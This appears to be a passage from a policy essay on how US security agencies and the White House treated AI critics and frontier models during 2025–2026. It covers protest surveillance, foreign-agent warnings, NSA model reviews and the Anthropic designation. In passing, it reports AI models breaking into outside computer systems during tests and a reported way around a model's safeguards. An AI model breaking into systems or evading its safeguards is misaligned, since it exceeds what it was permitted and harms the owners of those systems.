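The earliest known police warning came in December 2025, when the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center in Philadelphia said in a confidential bulletin that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. The center is one of the country's fusion centers, which share intelligence among local, state and federal police. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin for The Intercept and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*.

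The evidence in the bulletin was thin. It relied on news reports and social media posts, including one by an unnamed person who wanted to "burn down" data centers. It also cited a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. The center acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centers in the area, but it pointed to three planned facilities that could attract protests and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so the center was treating lawful conduct as a possible sign of terrorism. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, criticized the bulletin for associating AI skeptics with terrorists.

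The Philadelphia center was one of several agencies to address opposition to AI. The OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) dates WIRED's report on a collection of unpublished police and intelligence documents to May 26, 2026. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* describes more than 1,000 pages from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, and reports that agencies had monitored town hall meetings. One assessment came from New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*.

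The OECD's database of AI incidents listed the same news as an AI hazard, because the development and use of AI could plausibly lead to unrest or violence. The police reports focused instead on AI's critics as a possible source of danger.

Thousands of officers may read an intelligence bulletin before they police a protest or a planning meeting, even though it has no legal force. A named category of extremism also gives analysts a reason to keep looking for examples. This is the routine kind of securitization that Didier Bigo describes.

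Fusion centers also have a poor record of distinguishing threats from political activity. A Senate subcommittee concluded in 2012 that much of their reporting was of little use against terrorism and that some of it endangered civil liberties. Sledge and Biddle note that the centers had previously warned about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. These campaigns faced surveillance, but the government didn't take over the pipelines or the gas wells.

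### The search for a foreign hand

By June 2026, some Republicans in Congress were describing opposition to data centers as a possible Chinese operation. The leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block data centers. On June 10, Senator Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of left-wing nonprofits that he alleged was ultimately funded by the Chinese government (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). He complained that nobody in the network had faced charges. Congressman Lance Gooden made a similar request in July (Office of Congressman Lance Gooden, *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*).

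The suspicion had some basis. In a policy brief, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on a Chinese influence operation and compares the operation to a 2022 campaign in which covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants. In *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Owen (2026) says that people linked to the Chinese Communist Party have "aggressively amplified" American opponents of data centers while Beijing subsidizes its own data centers.

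Covert accounts can amplify residents' complaints about rising electricity bills, but they did not cause the bills to rise. Cotton's own letter accepts that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and strains on natural resources. When the Daily Caller News Foundation reported on the requests in June, no federal agency had reached a verified conclusion about Chinese influence. Even proof of an influence operation would do little to explain why so many people agreed with its message.

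President Trump at first treated the opposition as ordinary politics. In August he said that communities opposed to data centers were "making a mistake", according to Axios. He had also been pressing operators to supply their own power and pay for related infrastructure, which addressed the most common complaint.

Trump's tone changed within weeks. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) collects a series of his social media posts. On September 14 he wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He added, "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" In another post, he described people who say that AI will destroy the world or that data centers harm neighborhoods as revolutionaries for an evil cause. This is plainly a securitizing move, which presents the critics as a threat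 to America's lead over other countries.

### The Justice Department's warning

On September 16, two days after that post, the Justice Department issued a press release about unregistered foreign agents. Klippenstein presents it as a threat against AI's critics and quotes its warning of "criminal liability" for people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", including at public demonstrations. *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning* (Mills, 2026) reports as fact that the department threatened critics of AI and data centers.

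Klippenstein concedes that the release does not identify any particular protests, and he infers the connection from the timing and the president's posts. Others read the release differently. The Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement took it as an attempt to suppress protest against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba (*The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government*, 2026). In *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, a podcast on national security law, Aaron and Hickey (2026) treated the announcement as unusual. The law firm Wiley was calmer, and advised its clients that the announcement might signal more enforcement after a quiet year.

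The firm's alert, *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, quotes the release at length and explains the two laws behind it. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or individual to register and disclose the relationship. Its main purpose is transparency, but violations can be crimes. The second law, Section 951 of the federal criminal code, punishes people who act for a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors generally use it for conduct that resembles spying.

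Under both laws, the duties apply when someone acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government", according to the passage that Wiley quotes. A resident who opposes a data center for her own reasons is not China's agent, even if Chinese officials welcome her opposition. A court would probably insist on that distinction. But a small campaign group may not have a lawyer to explain it, and may stop accepting donations or working with foreign partners because it fears an investigation. PauseAI and similar groups are especially exposed because they have members in many countries and want an international agreement.

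The policy behind the release was also a year old. On September 25, 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. Dwyer and Burns note in *FARA Enforcement Gets a Major Shake-Up Under New Presidential Directive* that the memorandum explicitly orders investigations of possible FARA violations. The administration had therefore decided to look for foreign agents among its domestic opponents before the attacks on Gibson and Altman, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

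### Critical infrastructure

Another group of proposals would protect AI companies and their buildings. Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government sorts these systems into 16 sectors, including energy, dams and information technology. Each sector has a federal agency that shares warnings with the owners and helps them prepare for attacks and accidents.

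The critical infrastructure designation can limit public access to information, but it does not transfer ownership or create a general power to regulate. If a company voluntarily gives the government information about the security of its critical infrastructure and asks for protection, a 2002 law exempts that information from freedom of information requests. Several states also impose heavier penalties for trespassing on or damaging critical infrastructure, though each has its own list of what counts.

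In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, called for AI to be designated a critical sector in its own right. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw 2026) summarizes the 20-page report in which the group argues that AI has become a new category because almost every other critical sector now uses it. The group wants the president to make the designation through a national security memorandum, which would not need a vote in Congress.

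Boguslaw's article in *The American Prospect* presents the proposal as part of a campaign by AI industry groups. That is a little misleading, because Americans for Responsible Innovation favors stricter rules for AI and often opposes the industry. Its involvement matters for the backlash argument because a group that wants more oversight of AI has asked the national security system to do more to protect AI. Ole Wæver saw the same risk when environmental campaigners adopted the language of security.

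Boguslaw's unnamed sources told him that the designation would mainly increase surveillance of people who criticize AI, because companies and federal police could exchange more information about them. However, the Philadelphia bulletin shows that police can already circulate critics' posts without the designation. The concern is more serious with AI companies than with most infrastructure owners. A dam's operator knows little about the people who dislike it, but AI companies store the private conversations of a vast number of users, some of whom presumably tell a chatbot what they think of data centers.

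AI companies have also begun to watch their critics. Krištopaitytė reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was developing a system to track anti-AI activism. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which draws on reporting by *The Guardian*, says that major AI firms were hiring experts in national security and counterterrorism. SpaceX disclosed that it had paid $4 million in a year to Elon Musk's private security company, twice as much as two years earlier. Executives who have received threats have good reason to hire guards, but that reason does not extend to tracking activism, since most activists threaten no one.

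The government had not granted AI the new status by November 20, 2026, when Boguslaw reported that the lobbying continued. Earlier designations suggest that the status would change less than either side expects. In January 2017, the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure after Russian interference in the presidential election. Many state officials feared a federal takeover, but states and counties kept running elections. Britain gave data centers a similar status in September 2024, mainly because of cyberattacks and technical failures, and they remained privately owned.

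### Does suspicion feed violence?

Some researchers think that treating opponents as a security problem will produce more of the violence that officials fear. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism in his book *Stop the Machines*, puts much of the blame on official neglect. He told *The Guardian*, in a remark that AlterNet repeats, that if the authorities fail to regulate, "people affected are going to take action". Companies may make this worse by describing AI as inevitable and disruptive, which can create a sense of desperation, according to specialists in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs 2026).

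Yannick Veilleux-Lepage developed the argument more fully in an April 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. According to Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026), he thinks terrorism researchers have paid too much attention to how terrorists might use AI and too little to how AI might create grievances.

Veilleux-Lepage's central idea is an accountability gap, which arises because AI often spreads a decision across a long chain of people and machines. For example, an algorithm may deny a welfare benefit to someone its designers knew nothing about when they built it months earlier. The claimant has been harmed but cannot find anyone who decided to cause the harm. Research on political violence suggests that anger is more likely to turn violent when it has an identifiable target. Veilleux-Lepage therefore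 expects people to blame the people and facilities that represent AI in public, such as executives, data centers and the local politicians who approve them.

He adds that grievances have tended to escalate when people suffered tangible harm and believed they had no legitimate way to put it right. Surveillance of town hall meetings could strengthen that belief, because those meetings are one such way. He concludes that attempts to securitize opposition to AI would probably speed up the violence, and that governments should rely more on better governance than on policing.

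The argument is plausible but untested. Veilleux-Lepage presents it as a theoretical framework and does not claim to predict when violence will happen. The shooting in Indianapolis fits it quite well, since a councilor is a local stand-in for a distant industry. The Altman case fits less well, because the chief executive of OpenAI makes important decisions about AI. Firm policing also does not always make violence worse. British courts jailed the leaders of the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, and the campaign faded. But the courts punished them for what they had done, and left ordinary opponents of animal testing free to protest.

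Security practitioners reply that the danger already exists. HSToday describes online forums and protest networks that turn private frustration into a story of betrayal by particular companies and executives. The Counter Extremism Project is cautious about calling this a movement, but warns that existing counterterrorism categories may miss such people because they share no single ideology. The FBI has promised to prosecute violent attacks aggressively. Someone whose home has been shot at will reasonably expect the police to look for threats before the next attack.

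Identifying future attackers from their online posts is difficult because hostile words are common and attackers are very rare. Suppose a million people post angry comments about data centers and ten of them would commit violence. A screening method that caught nine of those ten and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would flag about 10,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of whom would be dangerous. Real methods are unlikely to be nearly as accurate, especially when analysts work from memes, as they did in Philadelphia.

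This calculation doesn't apply to a direct threat against a named person or building, which is strong evidence by itself and usually a crime. The police can investigate such threats without treating criticism of AI as a warning sign. Germany's Constitutional Court made a similar distinction in the Brokdorf case.

### How far the response reached

| Step | What its supporters called the danger | What it affects |
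|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia bulletin, December 2025 | Violent extremists | Critics' posts and protests |
| Federal and regional reports, made public in May 2026 | Anti-tech extremism | Critics' posts, protests and meetings |
| Requests from Congress, June and July 2026 | Chinese influence | Campaign groups and their funders |
| Justice Department warning, September 2026 | Unregistered foreign agents | Anyone acting for a foreign principal, in any cause |
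| Critical infrastructure status, still only a proposal on November 20, 2026 | Attacks on AI systems, or their failure | Companies and their facilities |

The backlash argument's first premise, that security agencies would take an interest in opposition to AI, clearly holds. They did so on much weaker grounds than the argument requires. Angry posts and the prospect of protests were enough to draw the Philadelphia center's attention, so nonviolence did not keep the movement out of police files. Avoiding violence may still limit what agencies can do next, since prosecutors must show courts evidence of a crime.

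Consent, the second premise, is harder to judge because officials hardly sought it. FARA dates from 1938, fusion centers spread after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the president can grant critical infrastructure status by himself. In a September post, Trump wrote that the "already existing" justice system was sufficient to look for what he called "BAD". In Paul Roe's terms, officials tried to identify a threat but had little need to mobilize support for new powers. They don't seem to have persuaded the public. Opposition to data centers was popular enough for candidates of both parties to adopt it, and after the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms, Republicans will lose control of the committees that had called for investigations.

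The third premise has not held so far. None of the five steps classifies AI research, puts a laboratory under military command or decides who may train a model. Even the proposed designation, which bears most directly on the technology, would leave the companies in charge of their systems. The agencies responded to AI's critics much as they had responded to pipeline opponents.

US agencies could weaken oversight of AI without acting on the models themselves. Trump's list of enemies, for example, included leakers. Veilleux-Lepage identifies disillusioned AI researchers who act out of moral injury as a possible insider threat, but notes that counterterrorism agencies mostly do not monitor such people. If agencies or companies began to look for them, they would be watching the employees most likely to report a danger.

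## What has driven state control of AI models so far

While police analysts were circulating bulletins about AI's critics, other security officials were gaining a say over the models. During 2026 the American government gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in assessing new models, issued an order that took two of them off the market for 19 days, and wrote a secret procedure for reviewing others. If public opposition helped cause these steps, they are the first real evidence from AI for the backlash argument. If officials acted for other reasons, the steps again cast doubt on the argument's fourth premise, that the state would not have taken control anyway.

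Officials had at least three possible reasons to control AI models besides public opposition. New models had become good at hacking, the United States wanted to stay ahead of China, and the Pentagon had quarreled with an AI company over military use. Evidence that opposition mattered could include officials citing protests or attacks, in public or in drafts, as a reason for controls. It could also include controls tightening after an outburst of opposition, or falling first on OpenAI, since protesters had blocked its entrances and someone had attacked its chief executive's home.

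### Government testing before 2026

Governments wanted to examine advanced models well before the attacks of April 2026. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, access to major new models before and after release.

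President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Days after that speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than subjects such as bias, and the institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Some observers thought Britain was also trying to please the Trump administration. Ministers did not present the change as a response to protesters, who were few at the time. Although its priorities changed, the institute stayed in the civilian science ministry and kept publishing test results.

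### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first American step of 2026 grew out of a contract under which Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on condition that nobody used them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion for the events that followed. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and it refused. On March 3 he declared that using Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and his department then ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) called the designation the first of its kind for an American company. Trump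 also ordered all other federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and Trump's wider ban. She called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her view that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after supposedly identifying it as a saboteur.

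On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read that law to cover any supplier able to alter a product so that it fails the government, whatever the supplier's motives. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation. They accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI regulation, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The same three judges had already called the refusal the "impetus" in April, when they declined to suspend the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's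 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that they were reluctant then to manage the military's AI purchases during an active conflict.

Judge Lin's ruling is the best evidence that dissent of any kind has caused a security measure against an AI model, because she made the finding with the government's own file in front of her. But the dissenter was a military supplier with a view about weapons, not members of the public protesting outside a data center. Both courts also traced the dispute to military use. The designation's immediate effect was to push Claude out of military systems, and it didn't bring Anthropic's research under the Pentagon.

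The designation may still have weakened a check on the military, because a supplier that can refuse certain uses is one of the few outsiders able to stop them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

### Mythos and the May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. According to Axios, Mythos was the first model to cause panic in Washington. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models.

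The administration reportedly considered making reviews mandatory, then dropped the idea. A draft executive order in May would have asked companies to voluntarily give the government up to 90 days of early access. In Lawfare, a publication on national security law, two commentators called the draft's vetting section "conspicuously hands-off" and linked White House policy after Mythos to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role. But AI companies worried about overregulation, and Trump called off the signing on May 21, the day it was due. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)).

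Rivalry with China worked against state control in this case, because Trump was willing to postpone a security measure that he thought might slow American companies down. This doesn't fit the view, common among AI's critics, that competition between states always pushes governments toward taking over the technology.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government choose together.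 The partners can use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in systems such as power grids and banks.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait longer. Press reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release.

The order also states that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part. It also saw the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as whether a model has acceptable values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

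Hacking ability is clearly the main cause of this order, and it is the only thing the test measures. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) named Mythos as a major driver of the government's discussions and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had added to the concern. The order mentions cyber threats and theft by adversaries, but not protests, attacks on AI companies or public distrust.

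The order's review period fell from 90 days to 30 between drafts because AI companies had complained. This is evidence against a link between the order and the attack on Sam Altman's home, which the timing alone could suggest because the attack happened in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos.

### The memorandum to the national security agencies

Three days later Trump signed a second document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. Several provisions seem to respond to the quarrel with Anthropic, although the text does not name the company. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and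 approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. Waivers can last at most a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) listed the termination rule among its main warnings to contractors.

The memorandum moves AI toward militarization by directing more of it to military uses, but it does not put any laboratory under military command. It also pushes against centralization, because it calls for models from many suppliers and criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Outsiders cannot assess the matters covered in its classified annex, which is due within 90 days.

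Military use and foreign rivalry explain the memorandum better than hacking does. Its opening section says that competitors have continued to build AI for war and espionage while American bureaucracy slowed adoption. Concern about theft would be enough to explain the one provision that could conceivably reflect public opposition. That provision offers willing companies help with vetting staff and with the "physical and cyber security" of data centers, and by June someone had fired at the home of a councilor who supported a data center. But the passage is about protecting American technology, and the only threat it names is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

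### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had to disable the models altogether. The Commerce Department's order came only ten days after the executive order had ruled out using its own review process as a licensing system.

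RANE (2026) attributes the order to a report that Amazon shared with the administration, describing a way around the safeguards. This worried the White House because China might gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. It says that the government's letter gave no details and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

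The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced, and the company began restoring access the next day.

The reported reasons for the ban are concern about hacking and fear of China. Rivalry with China favored control in this case, though three weeks earlier it had delayed the executive order. The government may also have acted out of a grudge, since it was fighting Anthropic in two courts at the time and its evidence, as the company describes it, was weak for so drastic a step. But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 as well. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners on June 26, then widely in July after the administration approved. Concern about hacking explains both cases, while a grudge against Anthropic can't explain the request to OpenAI.

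The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. If so, officials had again used an existing power, export control, which the government had used against encryption in the 1990s. They could use it without passing a new law or persuading the public.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary review framework on August 1 and chose not to publish it, but reporters learned some of its contents. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework does not restrict open models, which anyone can download and run, once developers have released them. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also reported that American open models were exempt. The White House showed the framework to selected companies, and *A secret AI review framework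 is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that these did not include most small and open-source developers.

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government offices for records about it, including the names of the participating companies and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the document was still secret. It was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

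Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, makes the fullest case that the result amounts to licensing in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that the government now sets the standard for powerful models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. He considers the system "voluntary" in name only, because companies could in theory refuse but have seen what happened to Anthropic. He fears that a president could secretly favor one company over another or give a political ally early access.

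Lawyers have replied that the administration lacks the authority for a licensing system. According to an analysis in Just Security, it could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and the courts would quickly stop an attempt. This is probably right about a formal permit, but it does not answer Conner's point about pressure, because a company that gives in to a request has nothing to challenge in court. Tech Policy Press described a process without published criteria, timelines or a legal basis, in which AI companies probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

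Calling this arrangement "licensing" still overstates the evidence. The government has formally blocked one company's models, for less than three weeks, and persuaded another to delay a general release. Outsiders don't know what would happen if a developer declined a review and released its model anyway. The arrangement counts as security control because an intelligence agency decides which models it covers and the test is classified. It is also a weak form of centralization, because the state is gaining the power to permit releases while private companies still develop the models.

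China, by comparison, has a real permit system. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The government mainly wanted to control political content, and no protest movement against AI preceded the rule. The title of Loesel's (2026) piece on American vetting plans, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, refers to this model. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis from a research center at Shanghai's Fudan University, describes the June measures as the shift named in its title. The Chinese system is far more coercive than the American one, but it is more open in one respect, because China has published the technical standard that its assessments use.

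### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord commits developers to four layers of checks: controls on what their models can do, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and creates no legal duties.

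The immediate cause of the accord was a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The signatories promised to ensure their models would not do this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted the accord as the US government's response to these failures, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

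Public fear may also have played a part, though no document confirms it. Two weeks earlier Trump had denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, and a ceremony about safety was one way to reassure voters before the midterms. Even if public fear did matter, it would not support the backlash argument, because the accord gave no security agency new power and left the companies to police themselves.

### How the causes compare

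| Step | Hacking ability | Rivalry with China | Military use | Public opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British renaming, February 2025 | One of several reasons | Little sign | Little sign | No sign |
| Anthropic designation, March 2026 | Little sign | Background | Main cause | No sign, but one judge found retaliation against a critical company |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Main cause | Delayed and weakened it | Little sign | No sign |
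| Memorandum, June 5 | Minor | Strong | Strong | No clear sign |
| Export order, June 12 | Main cause | Strong | Possible, through a grudge | No sign |
| Review framework, August | Main cause | Background | Little sign | No sign |
| Company accord, September 29 | Main cause | Background | Little sign | Possible |

Public opposition also doesn't explain which company faced controls first. OpenAI was the most prominent target of protest and the alleged target of the worst attack, yet the government acted against Anthropic in March and again in June. It approached OpenAI only when OpenAI had a model with similar abilities. The other violent incident that April, the attack on the Indianapolis councilor, concerned a data center, and none of the government's steps restricts where data centers can be built.

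Control also did not tighten as opposition grew. Trump used his harshest language about AI's critics in mid-September, and his next step on models was the voluntary accord. By then the Justice Department had issued its warning about foreign agents, so officials were capable of acting against the critics, but they did so separately from their policy on models.

This conclusion is uncertain because the framework, the classified annex and White House discussions might mention sabotage or unrest even though the public documents don't. Protect Democracy's lawsuit could eventually reveal some of that material. But the administration had little reason to hide such a motive. It publicly called critics traitors and revolutionaries, and could easily have added that models needed protection from them.

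AI's critics may have influenced the tools of state control more than the decision to use them. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks had argued for years that governments should test powerful models before release. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in the earlier order he revoked. Officials already had the idea of testing when Mythos alarmed them, and they gave much of the testing to the NSA. Anthropic, a developer rather than a protest group, did the most to raise the alarm when it said publicly that its own model was too dangerous to release. In Ole Wæver's terms, this was a securitizing move.

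### Does pressure bring civilian rules instead?

The opposite hypothesis, that public pressure leads to ordinary legislation, has fair support in US states. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and that protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed in December with a similar law. Civilian officials enforce both laws, and the public can read them. Earlier in December, Trump had ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court.

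Local opposition has been most effective against data centers, but refusing a permit or banning construction does not limit what a model can do.

Members of Congress have so far responded to pressure by proposing bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory reviews of advanced models in September 2025, seven months before Mythos, so the shock over hacking did not prompt every plan for federal review. Their bill would assign the reviews to the Energy Department, a civilian agency that also builds nuclear weapons. In 2026 other legislators introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner calls early attempts to deal with the problem.

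The elections of November 3, in which Democrats won both houses by wide margins, improved the prospects for such bills. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, found little sign that AI decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that wanted safety rules did well and industry-funded groups did poorly, which legislators will have noticed.

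On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. A judge may well decide that such a halt should be left to legislators, but the companies will still have to answer the suit in open court.

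Public pressure could also lead Congress to give security agencies a role. After Trump signed the June order, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI asked Congress to make government reviews mandatory. If Congress wrote the existing procedure into law unchanged, a civilian statute would rely on a classified test, and an intelligence agency would decide which models the statute covers. McMahon's atomic energy bill changed in much the same way between its introduction and passage. Campaigners who want public rules therefore have to consider who runs the tests as well as whether they are mandatory.

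### The position in early December 2026

Executive Order 14409 is in force, and no federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. One of the two designations of Anthropic stands. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case over that designation, and the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling on the other. The November lawsuit has only begun.

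Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and will be able to demand the review framework from the White House, by subpoena if necessary. Passing a law will be harder, because Trump can veto it and they would need Republican votes to override the veto. He has so far preferred arrangements he can change without Congress.

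## What secrecy does to AI oversight

The White House's AI review framework is a seven-page document that the government treats as secret, although an official said in August that it was unclassified. Democrats will gain the power to demand it in January 2027. The fifth premise of the backlash argument is that security control weakens oversight, and this seems most clearly true of classification. But secrecy can also protect people, and the fair comparison is with private AI companies, which also keep secrets.

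### What outsiders lose

Classification makes it harder for people outside a project to evaluate it. If a company publishes a safety test, a university researcher can look for mistakes in it and perhaps repeat it. Only people with a security clearance and an official need to know can check a classified result, and the agency that ran the test often decides who needs to know.

A president or a cleared official can still halt a classified project, but the pressure to do so often comes from outsiders. The Army's nerve agent test at Dugway, for example, became a scandal partly because ranchers could see the dead sheep.

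Secrecy makes it harder to hold people to account because employees who reveal wrongdoing to the public risk prison. American courts have not let people charged under the Espionage Act argue in their defense that a leak served the public interest. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance program and later talked to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Act with keeping secret documents. Their case collapsed a year later and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career. California's new law protects AI employees who raise concerns, but a state cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets.

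### The radiation experiments memo

The clearest evidence that officials use secrecy to protect themselves comes from the Atomic Energy Commission. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to set safety limits for workers in the bomb plants by learning how long plutonium stays in the body. Hardly any of the patients knew what they were being given.

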